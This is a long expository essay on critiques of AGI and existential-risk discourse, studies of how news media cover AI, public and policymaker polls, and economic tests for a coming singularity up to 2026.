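Gebru and Torres published the full argument in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across a wide range of tasks. They argue that the values behind the attempt to build AGI come from the British and American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They think many of the eugenicists' prejudices survive among the people building it, and that these people use the language of safety to avoid accountability. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru's research institute, DAIR, presents the paper as an answer to why companies want AGI at all.

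Some of the historical evidence linking transhumanism to eugenics is strong. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of Britain's Eugenics Society two years later. *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025), an overview of speculation about AI, adds evidence about Nick Bostrom. In 1996 Bostrom used a racial slur in an email to an extropian mailing list and claimed that white people were more intelligent than black people. He apologised and repudiated the email in 2023, but said he would leave the question of genetic differences between groups to others. His 2002 paper on existential risks also included "dysgenic pressures", the old eugenic fear that less intelligent people will have more children. In the same passage he wrote that IQ scores had been rising and that evolution was too slow for the problem to matter.

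The movements also share members and money. Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson all posted to the extropians' mailing list in the 1990s. In 2010 Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg met the investor Peter Thiel through the Singularity Summit, and he soon backed their new company, DeepMind.

The seven movements remain distinct, however, even though they share members. Ozy Brennan objected in *Asterisk*, a magazine with links to effective altruism, that Gebru and Torres treat very different philosophies as a single block. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said he had never met a cosmist. The label also covers people who want opposite policies. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called for a worldwide halt to training the largest AI systems. That October the investor Marc Andreessen published a manifesto in favour of building AI as fast as possible. In it he denounced a campaign against technology that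 he said went by names such as "existential risk" and "tech ethics", the second of which is Gebru's field.

The philosopher Seth Lazar complained that the account ignores other parts of AI's history. Researchers who met at Dartmouth College in 1956 already hoped to make machines simulate every feature of intelligence. Engineers can also want such a machine because it would be useful or profitable.

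Even a correct history would not refute the arguments for worrying about AI. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who developed the statistics of correlation, were leading eugenicists, but scientists still use correlation because anyone can check the mathematics. The history is much more relevant to judgements about value. When a longtermist says that a future of enhanced or simulated people would be worth enormous sacrifices, it is reasonable to ask who defined "enhanced" and who would make the sacrifices.

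Gebru and Torres end by recommending that researchers build systems for defined tasks, because engineers can design safety tests for a system only if they know what it is for. This recommendation doesn't depend on their historical argument. Yudkowsky would reject most of their paper, but he also thinks nobody should be building AGI now.

### How the AI safety community decides what to believe

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, appeared in the same issue of *First Monday*. It examines the AI safety community's epistemic culture, meaning the habits by which its experts produce knowledge and decide what to accept. The researchers found that effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety had brought several communities together, and that these ideas spread through forecasting,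 research papers, prize competitions, and online community-building through forums and career advice.

According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), Ahmed and colleagues found a close-knit network with its own jargon, a heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and a large influence on policy for its size. They also saw a risk of intellectual monoculture. In a talk abstract published by Princeton CITP, Ahmed said that the culture "fuses" moral convictions with claims about knowledge. Someone who joins because preventing extinction seems a moral duty may also adopt the community's estimate of how likely extinction is, even though the duty isn't evidence for the estimate.

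Prizes show both the openness and the limits of this culture. In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency trader Sam Bankman-Fried, offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would change its views about AI. Few organisations pay for criticism of their own views, but the largest prizes depended on how far an entry changed the fund's own probability estimates, not on a measurement or a correct prediction. The fund collapsed two months later along with Bankman-Fried's company, and he later went to prison for fraud.

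Monoculture is a particular problem for forecasts, because people who read the same essays tend to make the same mistakes. If *n* forecasters make equally large errors and any two of them have errors with a correlation of *r*, their average is only as accurate as that of

*n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)*

independent forecasters. With 100 forecasters and a correlation of 0.5, the result is 1.98. A survey of the whole group would therefore be hardly more informative than asking two people who had never met. Nobody has measured the correlation in the AI safety community, so this calculation shows only how much it could matter.

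Every science relies partly on trust, since no one repeats every experiment, but physicists can repeat one when they doubt its result. Outsiders can also repeat AI safety experiments on existing models, but they can't check a forecast about superintelligence. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, AI safety researchers escaped academia's baggage by building an intellectual world of their own, but perhaps lost some of academia's strengths.

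### Whose interests fear serves

When the heads of three AI companies signed a warning about AI, many people suspected a sales technique. The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) raised the question the same day. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, telling a television interviewer that people should be happy his company was "a little bit scared" of its own technology. Saying this makes the technology sound powerful. But the article also quotes Altman's 2016 comments about the end of the world, made when OpenAI was a non-profit with no chatbot to sell, so marketing can't fully explain his remarks.

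The Conversation's *No, AI probably won't kill us all* suggests another motive, since regulation would protect the leading companies from competitors. A licence costing $10 million a year, for example, would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company with $10 billion a year, but half the revenue of a start-up with $20 million. Grba also thinks companies warn of existential danger so that only the largest will be allowed to build AGI. In May 2023 Altman did ask American senators to create an agency that would license the most powerful models.

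The companies' behaviour only partly fits the theory that they wanted strict rules to keep competitors out. *Time* magazine obtained documents showing that in 2022 OpenAI had lobbied European officials not to class its general-purpose systems as high-risk. In 2024 OpenAI opposed a Californian bill that would have required developers of the largest models to follow written safety plans. If it had wanted to keep competitors out, it should have welcomed both measures. OpenAI seems instead to have liked regulation in general but disliked particular rules that would bind it. Meta, which gave away its models, had a different interest, and its president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, dismissed the warnings as speculative.

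Such motives are a good reason to give little weight to Altman's signature, but not to ignore Bengio, a university professor, or Hinton, who left Google that month to criticise the industry freely.

The science journalist Adam Becker made the broadest version of the charge in his book *More Everything Forever* (2025). He argues that technology billionaires believe in a kind of salvation that reduces every problem to a technical one, which conveniently makes their own businesses the solution. "Technology can't heal the world," he writes. "We have to do that ourselves." In a list of books for Nautilus, one writer praised Becker for exposing "apocalyptic and messianic fantasies" and for describing the faith in technology that he had grown up with.

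In a very hostile review, *The penalty of Adams*, Ćirković (2026) accuses Becker of contradicting himself. Ćirković argues that if superintelligence is an impossible fantasy, nobody needs rules to stop companies from building it. But people can reasonably regulate an attempt that is bound to fail, because the attempt itself can do harm. Alchemists could not make gold, but their mercury was still poisonous, and data centres use electricity and water whatever their owners hope to achieve. Becker's position is inconsistent only if he fears superintelligence itself. Ćirković also points out that Becker, who wrote of Silicon Valley's "kept futurists", had a grant from a billionaire's foundation. The grant is no more relevant to Becker's argument than Bostrom's donors are to Bostrom's.

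Grba's overview covers science fiction, religion, philosophy and business, and is better on funding than on the arguments. He reports that Open Philanthropy, whose main donor is a co-founder of Facebook, spent about $413 million on research into AI risks between 2012 and 2024. That is a large sum for an academic field, but less than 2 per cent of the private investment in generative AI in 2023 alone. He writes that Bostrom does not explain how superintelligence would emerge, although *Superintelligence* has a chapter on the possible routes. He also objects that no software would adopt domination as its ultimate purpose, but Bostrom treats control only as a means to other goals.

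Will Douglas Heaven, an editor at *MIT Technology Review*, wrote in 2023 that "AI doom follows AI hype". In October 2025 he went further and called AGI the most consequential conspiracy theory of the time. He thought it had the usual ingredients: a story flexible enough to survive failed predictions, a truth that only believers see, and a hope of salvation. The comparison is awkward because a conspiracy theory normally alleges a secret plot, whereas AI companies announce their plans to investors. His point about flexibility is stronger, because if a company can redefine AGI whenever a deadline approaches, no result can count against its promise.

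### AI as normal technology

Most of these critics offered no alternative to the forecast they rejected. In *Our Future Is Being Devoured By Feral Thought Experiments*, the political scientist Henry Farrell was still complaining in 2026 that policymakers mistook "moderately disciplined guesswork" about the singularity for prediction and lost sight of other possible futures. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, had described one such future in detail in their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They expect AI to transform the economy as electricity and the internet did, over decades and under human control.

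Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on separating several steps that people often treat as one. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start to use the products, and organisations slowly change how they work. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric motors for almost forty years, until they redesigned their buildings and trained their workers differently. Narayanan and Kapoor think the later steps will be especially slow where mistakes are dangerous. One widely used program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when researchers checked it in a hospital.

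A standard formula from computing shows why slow steps matter so much. If AI can speed up a share *p* of a process by a factor of *s*, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

*1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)*

Suppose a new drug takes three years of laboratory work and nine years of trials and approval, so that *p* is 0.25. If AI makes the laboratory work ten times faster, the whole process becomes only 1.29 times faster and still takes about nine years and four months. Even instant laboratory work would save only three years.

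Narayanan and Kapoor also defined "speculative" more exactly than most critics had. They call a risk speculative if nobody knows whether its true probability is zero, and further research could settle the question. Early in 2025, for example, astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, a speculative risk that better measurements soon ruled out. Nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because everyone agrees that it could happen and no measurement will show whether it will. They class a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals as speculative. On their definition, a speculative risk is worth investigating, as the astronomers did by continuing to observe the asteroid. But they think such risks are a bad basis for drastic policies, such as restricting powerful AI to a few companies, and would rather governments prepared society to withstand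 many kinds of shock.

Narayanan and Kapoor made some testable predictions. For instance, they doubted that AI would do much better than trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Their argument is weakest when applied to the AI industry itself. A hospital has good reasons to adopt AI slowly, but an AI company can use a new model in its own research on the day it is ready. "AI 2027", a scenario also published in April 2025, based its much faster forecast on that possibility. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that research has its own bottlenecks, such as expensive experiments and the need to learn from real use.

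Narayanan and Kapoor have since clarified their essay more than they have retracted it. In a guide published in September 2025, they wrote that many readers had taken "normal" to mean mundane or predictable, which they had not intended. That November they published a joint article with members of the AI 2027 team. Both sides agreed that AI would be at least as important as the internet, that nobody had yet solved how to align it with human goals, and that most existing benchmarks would probably soon be too easy. Narayanan and Kapoor also accepted that if a strong form of AGI were developed and deployed in the near future, it would not be a normal technology. They still thought this much less likely than their co-authors did.

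## What studies of news coverage and its readers have found

In 2023, both sides of the distraction dispute were guessing what newspapers printed about AI and how readers reacted. Several research teams have checked the coverage by content analysis, sorting many articles into categories and counting them. Fewer have run experiments on readers, and those experiments only partly show how readers react.

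### Thirty years of *The New York Times*

For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Fast and Horvitz searched more than 3 million articles published in *The New York Times* since January 1986 and extracted over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. Three paid online workers labeled each paragraph, rating how optimistic it was and marking any hopes or fears it expressed. The options included loss of control, a good or bad singularity, and a good or bad merger of people with machines.

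Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the thirty years. The workers found loss of control in only 231 paragraphs, though by the end of the period the share of AI articles that included it had more than tripled since the 1980s. In the newspaper's own keywords, AI articles were most closely associated with "science fiction" in the early 1990s, and "doomsday" became characteristic of them after 2010.

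The count of 231 may be too high, because one worker's tick was enough to put a paragraph in a category. When Fast and Horvitz tested this rule on another fear, military uses of AI, about one in five of the ticked paragraphs did not express it. Requiring two ticks removed the errors but also excluded 41 per cent of the genuine cases.

Horvitz had co-chaired the 2009 AAAI panel, and the study took some of its categories from the panel's work. One of the study's examples of growing fear is the *Times* story that described the panel's scientists as "alarmed". The panel's report was mostly sceptical, but the story still counts as fear because a content analysis records what a newspaper printed.

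### Britain and Germany before ChatGPT

For *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen studied 760 articles published by six British outlets in the first eight months of 2018. They reported that nearly 60 per cent of the articles concerned companies' products, announcements or initiatives. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities, and 12 per cent of the articles mentioned Elon Musk. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) quotes their finding that right-leaning outlets emphasised economics and geopolitics, while left-leaning ones emphasised ethical problems such as discrimination.

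Brennen and his colleagues gave no headline figure for superintelligence or extinction. But in a later paper on British coverage, they argued that journalists had created the expectation of a "pseudo-artificial general intelligence", a set of technologies that could solve almost any problem. If they are right, British readers saw speculation about AI largely in the form of promises about products, and a count of doomsday stories would miss it.

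The German evidence is more precise. In *Everything, but hardly any science fiction*, Kieslich, Došenović and Marcinkowski (2022) collected 4,968 articles from 2018 to 2021 that mentioned AI in the title or opening paragraph. They used a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that often appear together and estimates how much of each article belongs to each group. People then read sample articles and named the groups.

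Seven economic topics, such as trade fairs, investment and new gadgets, made up 32 per cent of the coverage. A topic called "AI in Fiction" made up 4.2 per cent, and "Future AI", which covers utopias, dystopias and superintelligence, made up 2.7 per cent. Only 27 of the 4,968 articles were mainly about the distant future. The fiction topic covers articles about novels, films and television, so it leaves out business stories that compare a real product to the Terminator. The study's title therefore describes the articles' subjects fairly, but the study didn't measure how often reporters borrowed images from science fiction.

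In *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?*, Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues analysed 818 images from AI articles published in six German print media in 2019 and 2022–23. They found more human figures than robots. Max Tegmark had complained of countless articles illustrated with armed robots, but he may have been describing British and American papers, or mainly remembering the images that annoyed him.

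Many experts share his impression. Participants interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that the dominant stories came from Hollywood and science fiction and distracted the public from what AI could currently do. The German counts suggest that this would not be true of newspapers, though it may be true of films.

### News coverage after ChatGPT

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, compared news coverage of AI in the six months before and after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. They collected 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, including the BBC, Fox News and The Times of India. A program labelled the "semantic frames" in every sentence about AI, which are much smaller than the frames Robert Entman described. The verb "warn", for example, evokes a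 warning frame, with roles for the person who gives the warning and the thing it concerns.

The share of articles with at least one danger-related frame rose from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent. Articles also mentioned AI more often after the release, so the program had more sentences in which to find such a frame. But danger-related frames also grew from 1.76 to 2.19 per cent of all frames, so the additional mentions don't explain the whole increase. The share of warning frames roughly tripled.

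Two people then independently coded 400 of the sentences with a danger-related frame, half from each period. The share presenting AI as the source of the danger rose from 35 to 64 per cent by one coder's count and from 31 to 67.5 per cent by the other's. Much of the increase came from specific problems such as fraud and cheating in exams. Vague threats also roughly doubled, to between 28 and 31 per cent of the sentences. Ryazanov and his colleagues did not count extinction separately, and their data ended on 31 May 2023, the day after the Center for AI Safety's statement.

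The number of articles grew much faster than the share that mentioned danger. Monthly articles on the sampled sites rose from 132 to 842, and those with a danger-related frame rose from about 50 to about 380. If the share had stayed at 37.7 per cent, there would still have been about 320. A reader in 2023 could easily have felt surrounded by alarm even if editors' attitudes had not changed.

In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) found 318 opinion pieces mentioning AI in Swedish newspapers between 2000 and October 2023. They kept the 74 that were really about AI and divided them between three readers, who classed 32 as "no risk", 31 as about short-term risks and 11 as about long-term risks, defined as hypothetical scenarios or existential threats. Academics other than computer scientists wrote most of the 11, and one mathematician wrote four of them.

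Coverage of short-term risks also grew faster than coverage of long-term ones after ChatGPT's release. One member of the team, Moa Johansson, had co-written an opinion piece in February 2023 whose title translates as "Scares about AI hide the real problems". The team disclosed this and had someone else code her article. But only one person coded each piece, so it is unknown how often two coders would have disagreed about whether a risk was hypothetical.

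The largest count, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), covers 42,853 English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to find articles that reported a negative effect of AI, and it identified 16,312. Half of these described harm to society, such as lost jobs or political deception, and a third described legal harms, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Existential risks appeared in 7.2 per cent and environmental risks in 1.9 per cent.

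Existential risks were somewhat more common in right-wing outlets (9.1 per cent) than in left-wing ones (6.8 per cent), and in Europe and the Middle East than elsewhere. These small differences should be treated with caution, because about 15 per cent of GPT-4o's labels were plainly wrong when the team compared them with 1,060 labels assigned by people. Errors matter most for rare categories. If GPT-4o wrongly found an existential risk in 2 per cent of the articles that mentioned none, about 300 of the roughly 1,180 articles it counted would be mistakes.

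In their companion study, the same three researchers examined 12,385 articles from six countries but did not count coverage of extinction separately. They included it in "AI system safety, failures and limitations", a category that accounted for 20 per cent of the American articles. Within that category, right-wing American outlets wrote mainly about catastrophe and loss of control, while left-wing ones wrote about chatbots with weak safeguards, so the 20 per cent does not measure doomsday coverage alone.

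The table below converts the available counts to a share of all the AI material in each sample.

| Study | Nearest measure of superintelligence or extinction | Share of the AI material |
|---|---|---|
| Fast and Horvitz, 1986–2016 | 231 paragraphs on loss of control, out of more than 8,000 | Under 3% |
| Kieslich and colleagues, 2018–2021 | The "Future AI" topic | 2.7% |
| Allaham and colleagues, 2022–2024 | About 1,180 articles on existential risk, out of 42,853 | 2.8% |
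| Bruinsma and colleagues, 2000–2023 | 11 opinion pieces on long-term risk, out of 74 | 15% |

The agreement near 3 per cent is partly a coincidence, since one team counted paragraphs, another topics and another whole articles. Still, none of these three very different samples supports the complaint that doomsday stories dominate AI news. Such stories appear more often on opinion pages, where people are more likely to argue about the future. Counts also give every article equal weight, so they can't show whether a front-page extinction story reached more readers than thirty product reviews.

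### Transhumanism and the label "speculative"

No published content analysis appears to have counted how often newspapers call the singularity or transhumanism speculative. Bruinsma and his colleagues come closest with their category for hypothetical risks, but coders, not journalists, decided which risks were hypothetical. *An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024) presents an index of "AI anxiety" that measures how far European and American headlines make AI seem autonomous, opaque and independent of people, but not whether they call such ideas speculative.

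Transhumanism has received even less attention. Fast and Horvitz found that coverage of a good merger of people and machines became more common over the thirty years they studied. This category included favourable discussion of transhumanism, but also artificial limbs for disabled people, which most readers would not think of as transhumanist.

Brad Partridge and colleagues (2011) read 142 newspaper articles from 2008 to 2010 about a modest form of enhancement, healthy people taking prescription drugs to think better. Of these articles, 95 per cent mentioned a possible benefit and 58 per cent a risk or side effect. Only 15 per cent questioned whether the drugs worked in healthy people, so few of the reporters treated the benefits as speculation. This finding may not apply to coverage of mind uploading.

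Some people think of AI as futuristic. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020) surveyed about 10,000 people in eight countries and grouped their feelings about AI under the four words in its title. But a person who calls AI futuristic may just mean that it is impressive, not that claims about it lack evidence.

### Do extinction stories distract readers?

If a survey finds that people who read alarming articles about AI worry more about it, the articles may have caused the worry, or worried people may have chosen the articles. Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning what people read. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) used this method in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* to test the charge that talk of existential risk draws attention away from the harms AI already causes.

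Researchers ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, and registered their plans in advance so that they could not choose a convenient analysis afterwards. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits, and then said how much various dangers worried them. The catastrophic headlines increased concern about catastrophe but did not reduce concern about immediate harms. Whatever they had read, participants worried much more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

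A result of "no effect" is only convincing if the experiment was large enough to detect one. If equal numbers see each of two kinds of headline, the margin of error on the difference between them is roughly

*1.96 × √(2/n)*

standard deviations, where *n* is the number of people in each group. Dividing 10,800 people evenly between the three kinds of headline gives 3,600 per group and a margin of about 0.05. On a five-point scale of concern with a typical spread of one point, that is a twentieth of a point. A single experiment of 3,600 people would have a margin of about 0.08. These are rough figures, but they suggest that any distraction large enough to matter would have shown up.

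The experiments tested what readers feel just after seeing a few headlines, which may differ from what they feel after years of them. Hoes and Gilardi did not test two other claims in *Nature*'s editorial, that doomsday stories helped companies attract investment and that they gave executives too much influence over policy. Hoes was suitably careful in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

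She was less careful on social media, where she summarised the result as people caring more about current threats than about "sci-fi doom", according to the blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*. The post's author called the phrase totally inappropriate but accepted the finding. The study's abstract also describes the extinction story as "largely speculative". If Hoes and Gilardi had a bias, their wording suggests it was against the extinction stories they cleared.

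They varied the story but not the label, so their results can't show what happens when a newspaper calls a warning speculative. Testing that would require showing two groups the same warning and adding the word for only one of them. The closest evidence comes from five experiments by Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020), in which 5,780 people read statistics on matters such as unemployment. When readers were told that a figure was uncertain, they trusted the figure and its source slightly less, mostly when the uncertainty was described in words rather than as a numerical range. A vague word such as "speculative" might therefore reduce trust in a warning more than a range of probabilities would, but nobody has tested this on warnings about AI.

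### Science fiction and mind uploading

Michael Laakasuo and colleagues (2018) ran four studies, with 952 participants, on why people approve or disapprove of mind uploading. The studies used a story about a scientist who transfers his mind to a computer. People who were more familiar with science fiction approved of the transfer much more. Those who were easily disgusted by sexual matters, or who attached great moral importance to purity, were more likely to condemn it. People who were anxious about death tended to be more accepting.

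The link between reading science fiction and favouring uploading does not show that the reading causes the approval. People who already like the idea may choose to read novels about it, and a general taste for novelty could lead to both. The link between fear of death and approval of uploading fits what Kelly and Shermer had suspected about singularity forecasters, but approving of a technology is different from believing it will arrive.

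Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested cause and effect more directly in a 2018 survey experiment on autonomous weapons, *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* Americans who had seen more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to such weapons. Reminding people of the films just before asking about the weapons did not shift opinion overall, although it strengthened the link between viewing and opposition among the keenest viewers. Years of watching films may still influence people even if a brief reminder does not, but the correlation between viewing and opposition is not evidence that the films caused it.

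In a small field experiment, Martina Mara and Markus Appel (2015) gave some people a short science-fiction story before they met a humanlike robot. These people found the robot less eerie than others did, because the story gave it a meaning that made it easier to accept. Finding a robot less eerie is far from changing one's mind about superintelligence, but the result shows that fiction can reassure people as well as frighten them.

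### What people say about enhancement

The Pew Research Center, a polling organisation in Washington, has asked Americans several times whether they would want transhumanist technologies for themselves.

| Survey | Technology | Would want it | Would not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Treatments that let people live to at least 120 | 38% | 56% |
| 2016 | A brain implant that improves concentration and thinking | 32% | 66% |
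| 2016 | Synthetic blood that improves speed and stamina | 35% | 63% |
| 2021 | A brain implant that speeds up thinking | 20% | 78% |

Pew described brain implants differently in its two surveys, so some of the fall in support for them may come from the wording. In the 2021 survey of 10,260 adults, 56 per cent thought widespread use of the implants would be bad for society and 13 per cent thought it would be good. Opinion was evenly divided on editing babies' genes to prevent serious disease, with 30 per cent saying it would be good for society and 30 per cent saying it would be bad. People seem much more willing to accept a technology that prevents illness than one that enhances healthy people.

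A British survey found a more positive view of longer lives than Pew did in 2013. Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal (2019) described eight common stories about AI, four hopeful and four frightening, to 1,078 people. Only two, AI making life easier and AI extending life, left people more excited than concerned. The difference from Pew's result may be national, but the questions were also quite different. "Extending life" could mean five more healthy years, while Pew asked about living to an age that almost nobody reaches.

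None of these polls shows that people opposed the technology because they doubted the evidence for it. Pew asked people to suppose that the technology existed, so even respondents who considered it science fiction had to say whether it would be welcome. Most of the opposition was therefore to the technology itself.

### Polls on AI risk

Pew has also asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. The share who said they were more concerned was 37 per cent in 2021 and 38 per cent in December 2022. It rose to 52 per cent by August 2023 and then barely changed, at 51 per cent in 2024 and 50 per cent in June 2025.

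The jump in worry came in the same months as the increase in press warnings that Ryazanov and his colleagues found, so news coverage may have caused it. But in those months many people also used a chatbot for the first time or saw colleagues or pupils using one, which could have worried them even if they hadn't read the news. The polls can't separate these explanations because the changes happened at the same time.

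AI experts are much more hopeful than the public. In 2024 Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 people who worked on or studied AI. Among the experts, 56 per cent expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17 per cent of the public. Pew asked both groups about AI in general, so an expert could expect great benefits and still think extinction possible. The median researcher in AI Impacts' surveys gave extinction a 5 per cent chance.

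Answers to poll questions about extinction vary widely depending on how pollsters ask them. In May 2023, 61 per cent of Americans told Reuters and Ipsos that AI posed a risk to humanity. That spring, the research organisation Rethink Priorities gave 2,444 Americans a list of possible causes of human extinction and asked which was the most likely. Only 4 per cent chose AI, while 42 per cent chose nuclear war. These results are compatible, because a person can see AI as a risk and still think another cause of extinction is more likely.

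In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, polled 2,000 American adults and found that 64 per cent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe, or should never be developed. Most people would probably say the same of any powerful technology if asked whether it should be proven safe first, so the poll is better evidence that Americans favour caution than that they expect a superintelligence.

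### Legislators and officials

Much less is known about policymakers' views. Sophia Hatz and colleagues surveyed local officials in the United States in 2022 and 2023. The officials expected AI to increase surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation, and many felt too poorly informed to make decisions about it. A majority favoured government oversight. Support among Republican officials rose to a majority between the two surveys, but ChatGPT's release and the warnings of 2023 both came in that interval, so it is unclear which of them, if either, caused the change, as with the change Pew found.

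None of the Swedish opinion pieces by politicians concerned long-term risk. That sounds like a deliberate silence, but the sample contained only about a dozen such pieces. If politicians had been as likely as everyone else to choose the subject, the chance that none of twelve would do so is

*(63/74)¹² ≈ 0.14*

or about one in seven. The Swedish data are therefore weak evidence that politicians avoid the subject, let alone that they avoid it because it sounds speculative.

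*WHO and artificial intelligence*, a study of the World Health Organization, borrows a distinction between "strong" narratives about AI, such as superintelligence and the singularity, and "weak" ones about specific applications. Bory and colleagues, who devised the distinction, saw a "remarkable ambivalence" between the two in policy documents. Strong narratives also include any account of AI as a powerful force that requires urgent action. An official could use such an account without believing in superintelligence, so even a full count of strong narratives would provide little evidence of how officials regard superintelligence.

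Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff ran one of the few experiments on legislators. Working with a policy organisation, they emailed 7,355 American state legislators about AI, randomly assigning them to receive a story, expert information, or neither. Stories and expert information each led more legislators' offices to follow up the material, and were about equally effective. The experiment measured clicks, not beliefs or votes. It still shows that a story can get a legislator's attention as easily as evidence can, which would help both people who warn about AI and people who mock the warnings.

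## Attempts to measure a coming singularity, 2015–2026

Since 2015, several researchers have tried to find out whether a singularity is coming by identifying quantities that ought to change beforehand. Economists looked for these changes in national statistics, and AI researchers looked for them in the performance of AI systems. By late 2026, AI systems were improving fast, but the economy was growing much as before.

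### Nordhaus's economic tests

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who won a Nobel prize in 2018 for his work on climate change, treated the singularity as a claim about economic growth. He proposed tests for it in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2015), revised them (Nordhaus, 2017) and then published the final article (Nordhaus, 2021). In the 2017 version he set the threshold at growth of 20 per cent a year, a rate that doubles an economy in under four years.

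The cost of a standard computation had fallen by about 53 per cent a year since 1940, but Nordhaus pointed out that this need not speed up the rest of the economy. People may love their phones, he wrote, but they "cannot eat the electronic output". The effect on the whole economy depends on how easily businesses can replace labour and materials with computing, which is measured by the elasticity of substitution. If computing halves in price relative to labour and the elasticity is 1.25, businesses use 2.4 times as much computing per worker, and their spending on it relative to wages rises by 19 per cent. If the elasticity is 0.75, spending on computing relative to wages falls by 16 per cent.

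If the elasticity of substitution is above 1, computing takes a growing share of the economy and helps to produce more computers, so growth keeps accelerating. If it is below 1, the slowly growing inputs limit economic growth, however cheap computing becomes. Nordhaus simulated an economy with an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that improves by 10 per cent a year, and growth exceeded the range of his chart after about 70 years. Wages also soared, although almost all income went to the owners of capital.

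He first looked at what Americans buy. Across 89 categories of spending since 1929, the categories whose prices fell fastest took a slightly smaller share of budgets, which slowed total growth by about 0.1 per cent a year. He then applied six tests to production.

| Expected before a singularity | What Nordhaus found in American data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The elasticity between capital and labour is above 1 | It is close to 1 | Ambiguous |
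| Productivity growth accelerates | It peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1% a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
| Capital takes a rising share of income | The share rose by almost half a percentage point a year after 2000 | Positive |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | It had slowly shrunk relative to output since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | The share was rising, though not for computers themselves | Positive |
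| Official figures hide large gains from computing | Industries that use computers showed no unexplained surge | Negative |

Nordhaus concluded each time that the singularity was not near, and even his positive results suggested a long wait. The 2015 draft had seven indicators, and Futurism reported that two of them were positive. In his simulation, growth passed 20 per cent when capital received about 80 per cent of income. At the recent rate of increase, capital's share would reach that level around 2100, give or take twenty years.

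Nordhaus's tests would probably detect a singularity that built up over decades, as in his simulation, but could miss one that began suddenly. If machines start to improve themselves only after they reach a certain level of ability, economic data from before that point would look normal. A participant in *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum discussion of the article, objected that Nordhaus had used fairly short-term data and a model with strong assumptions. But Nordhaus had said in advance what would count as evidence, so other economists could repeat the tests.

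### The tests in 2026

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates some of the tests every month. It keeps three of Nordhaus's six, splits some of them into several measures, and adds others such as interest rates and electricity generation, for a total of twelve indicators. Its researchers left out the ratio of capital to output because they think it could eventually fall during an AI-driven boom, as each machine produces more. If they are right, Nordhaus's negative result on that test was not evidence against a singularity.

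For each indicator, the researchers simulate what would have happened if its long-term trend had gone flat in 2010. They count the real figure as mild evidence of a transformation if it is higher than 80 per cent of the simulations, and as strong evidence if it is higher than 95 per cent. These were the results on 1 July 2026:

| Evidence | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
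| Mild | Real interest rates; information equipment as a share of all equipment; software's share of software and research assets; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, in total factor productivity, in labour productivity and in energy use; two measures of capital's share along supply chains |

Six of the twelve were above the 80 per cent line, compared with the two or three expected by chance alone. But the simulations assume a flat trend after 2010, so a share that keeps rising at its old pace can count as strong evidence. The lab describes both of its strong indicators as continuing their historical trends. The measures of growth itself were all neutral, and the lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation".

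Less than two weeks later the lab released *We Must Act Now* (2026), in which sixteen Nobel laureates and other economists and AI researchers warned that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. The two publications are compatible, because the lab tracks effects that have already happened, which it says it prefers to "more leading, speculative indicators", while the statement concerns AI much more powerful than today's.

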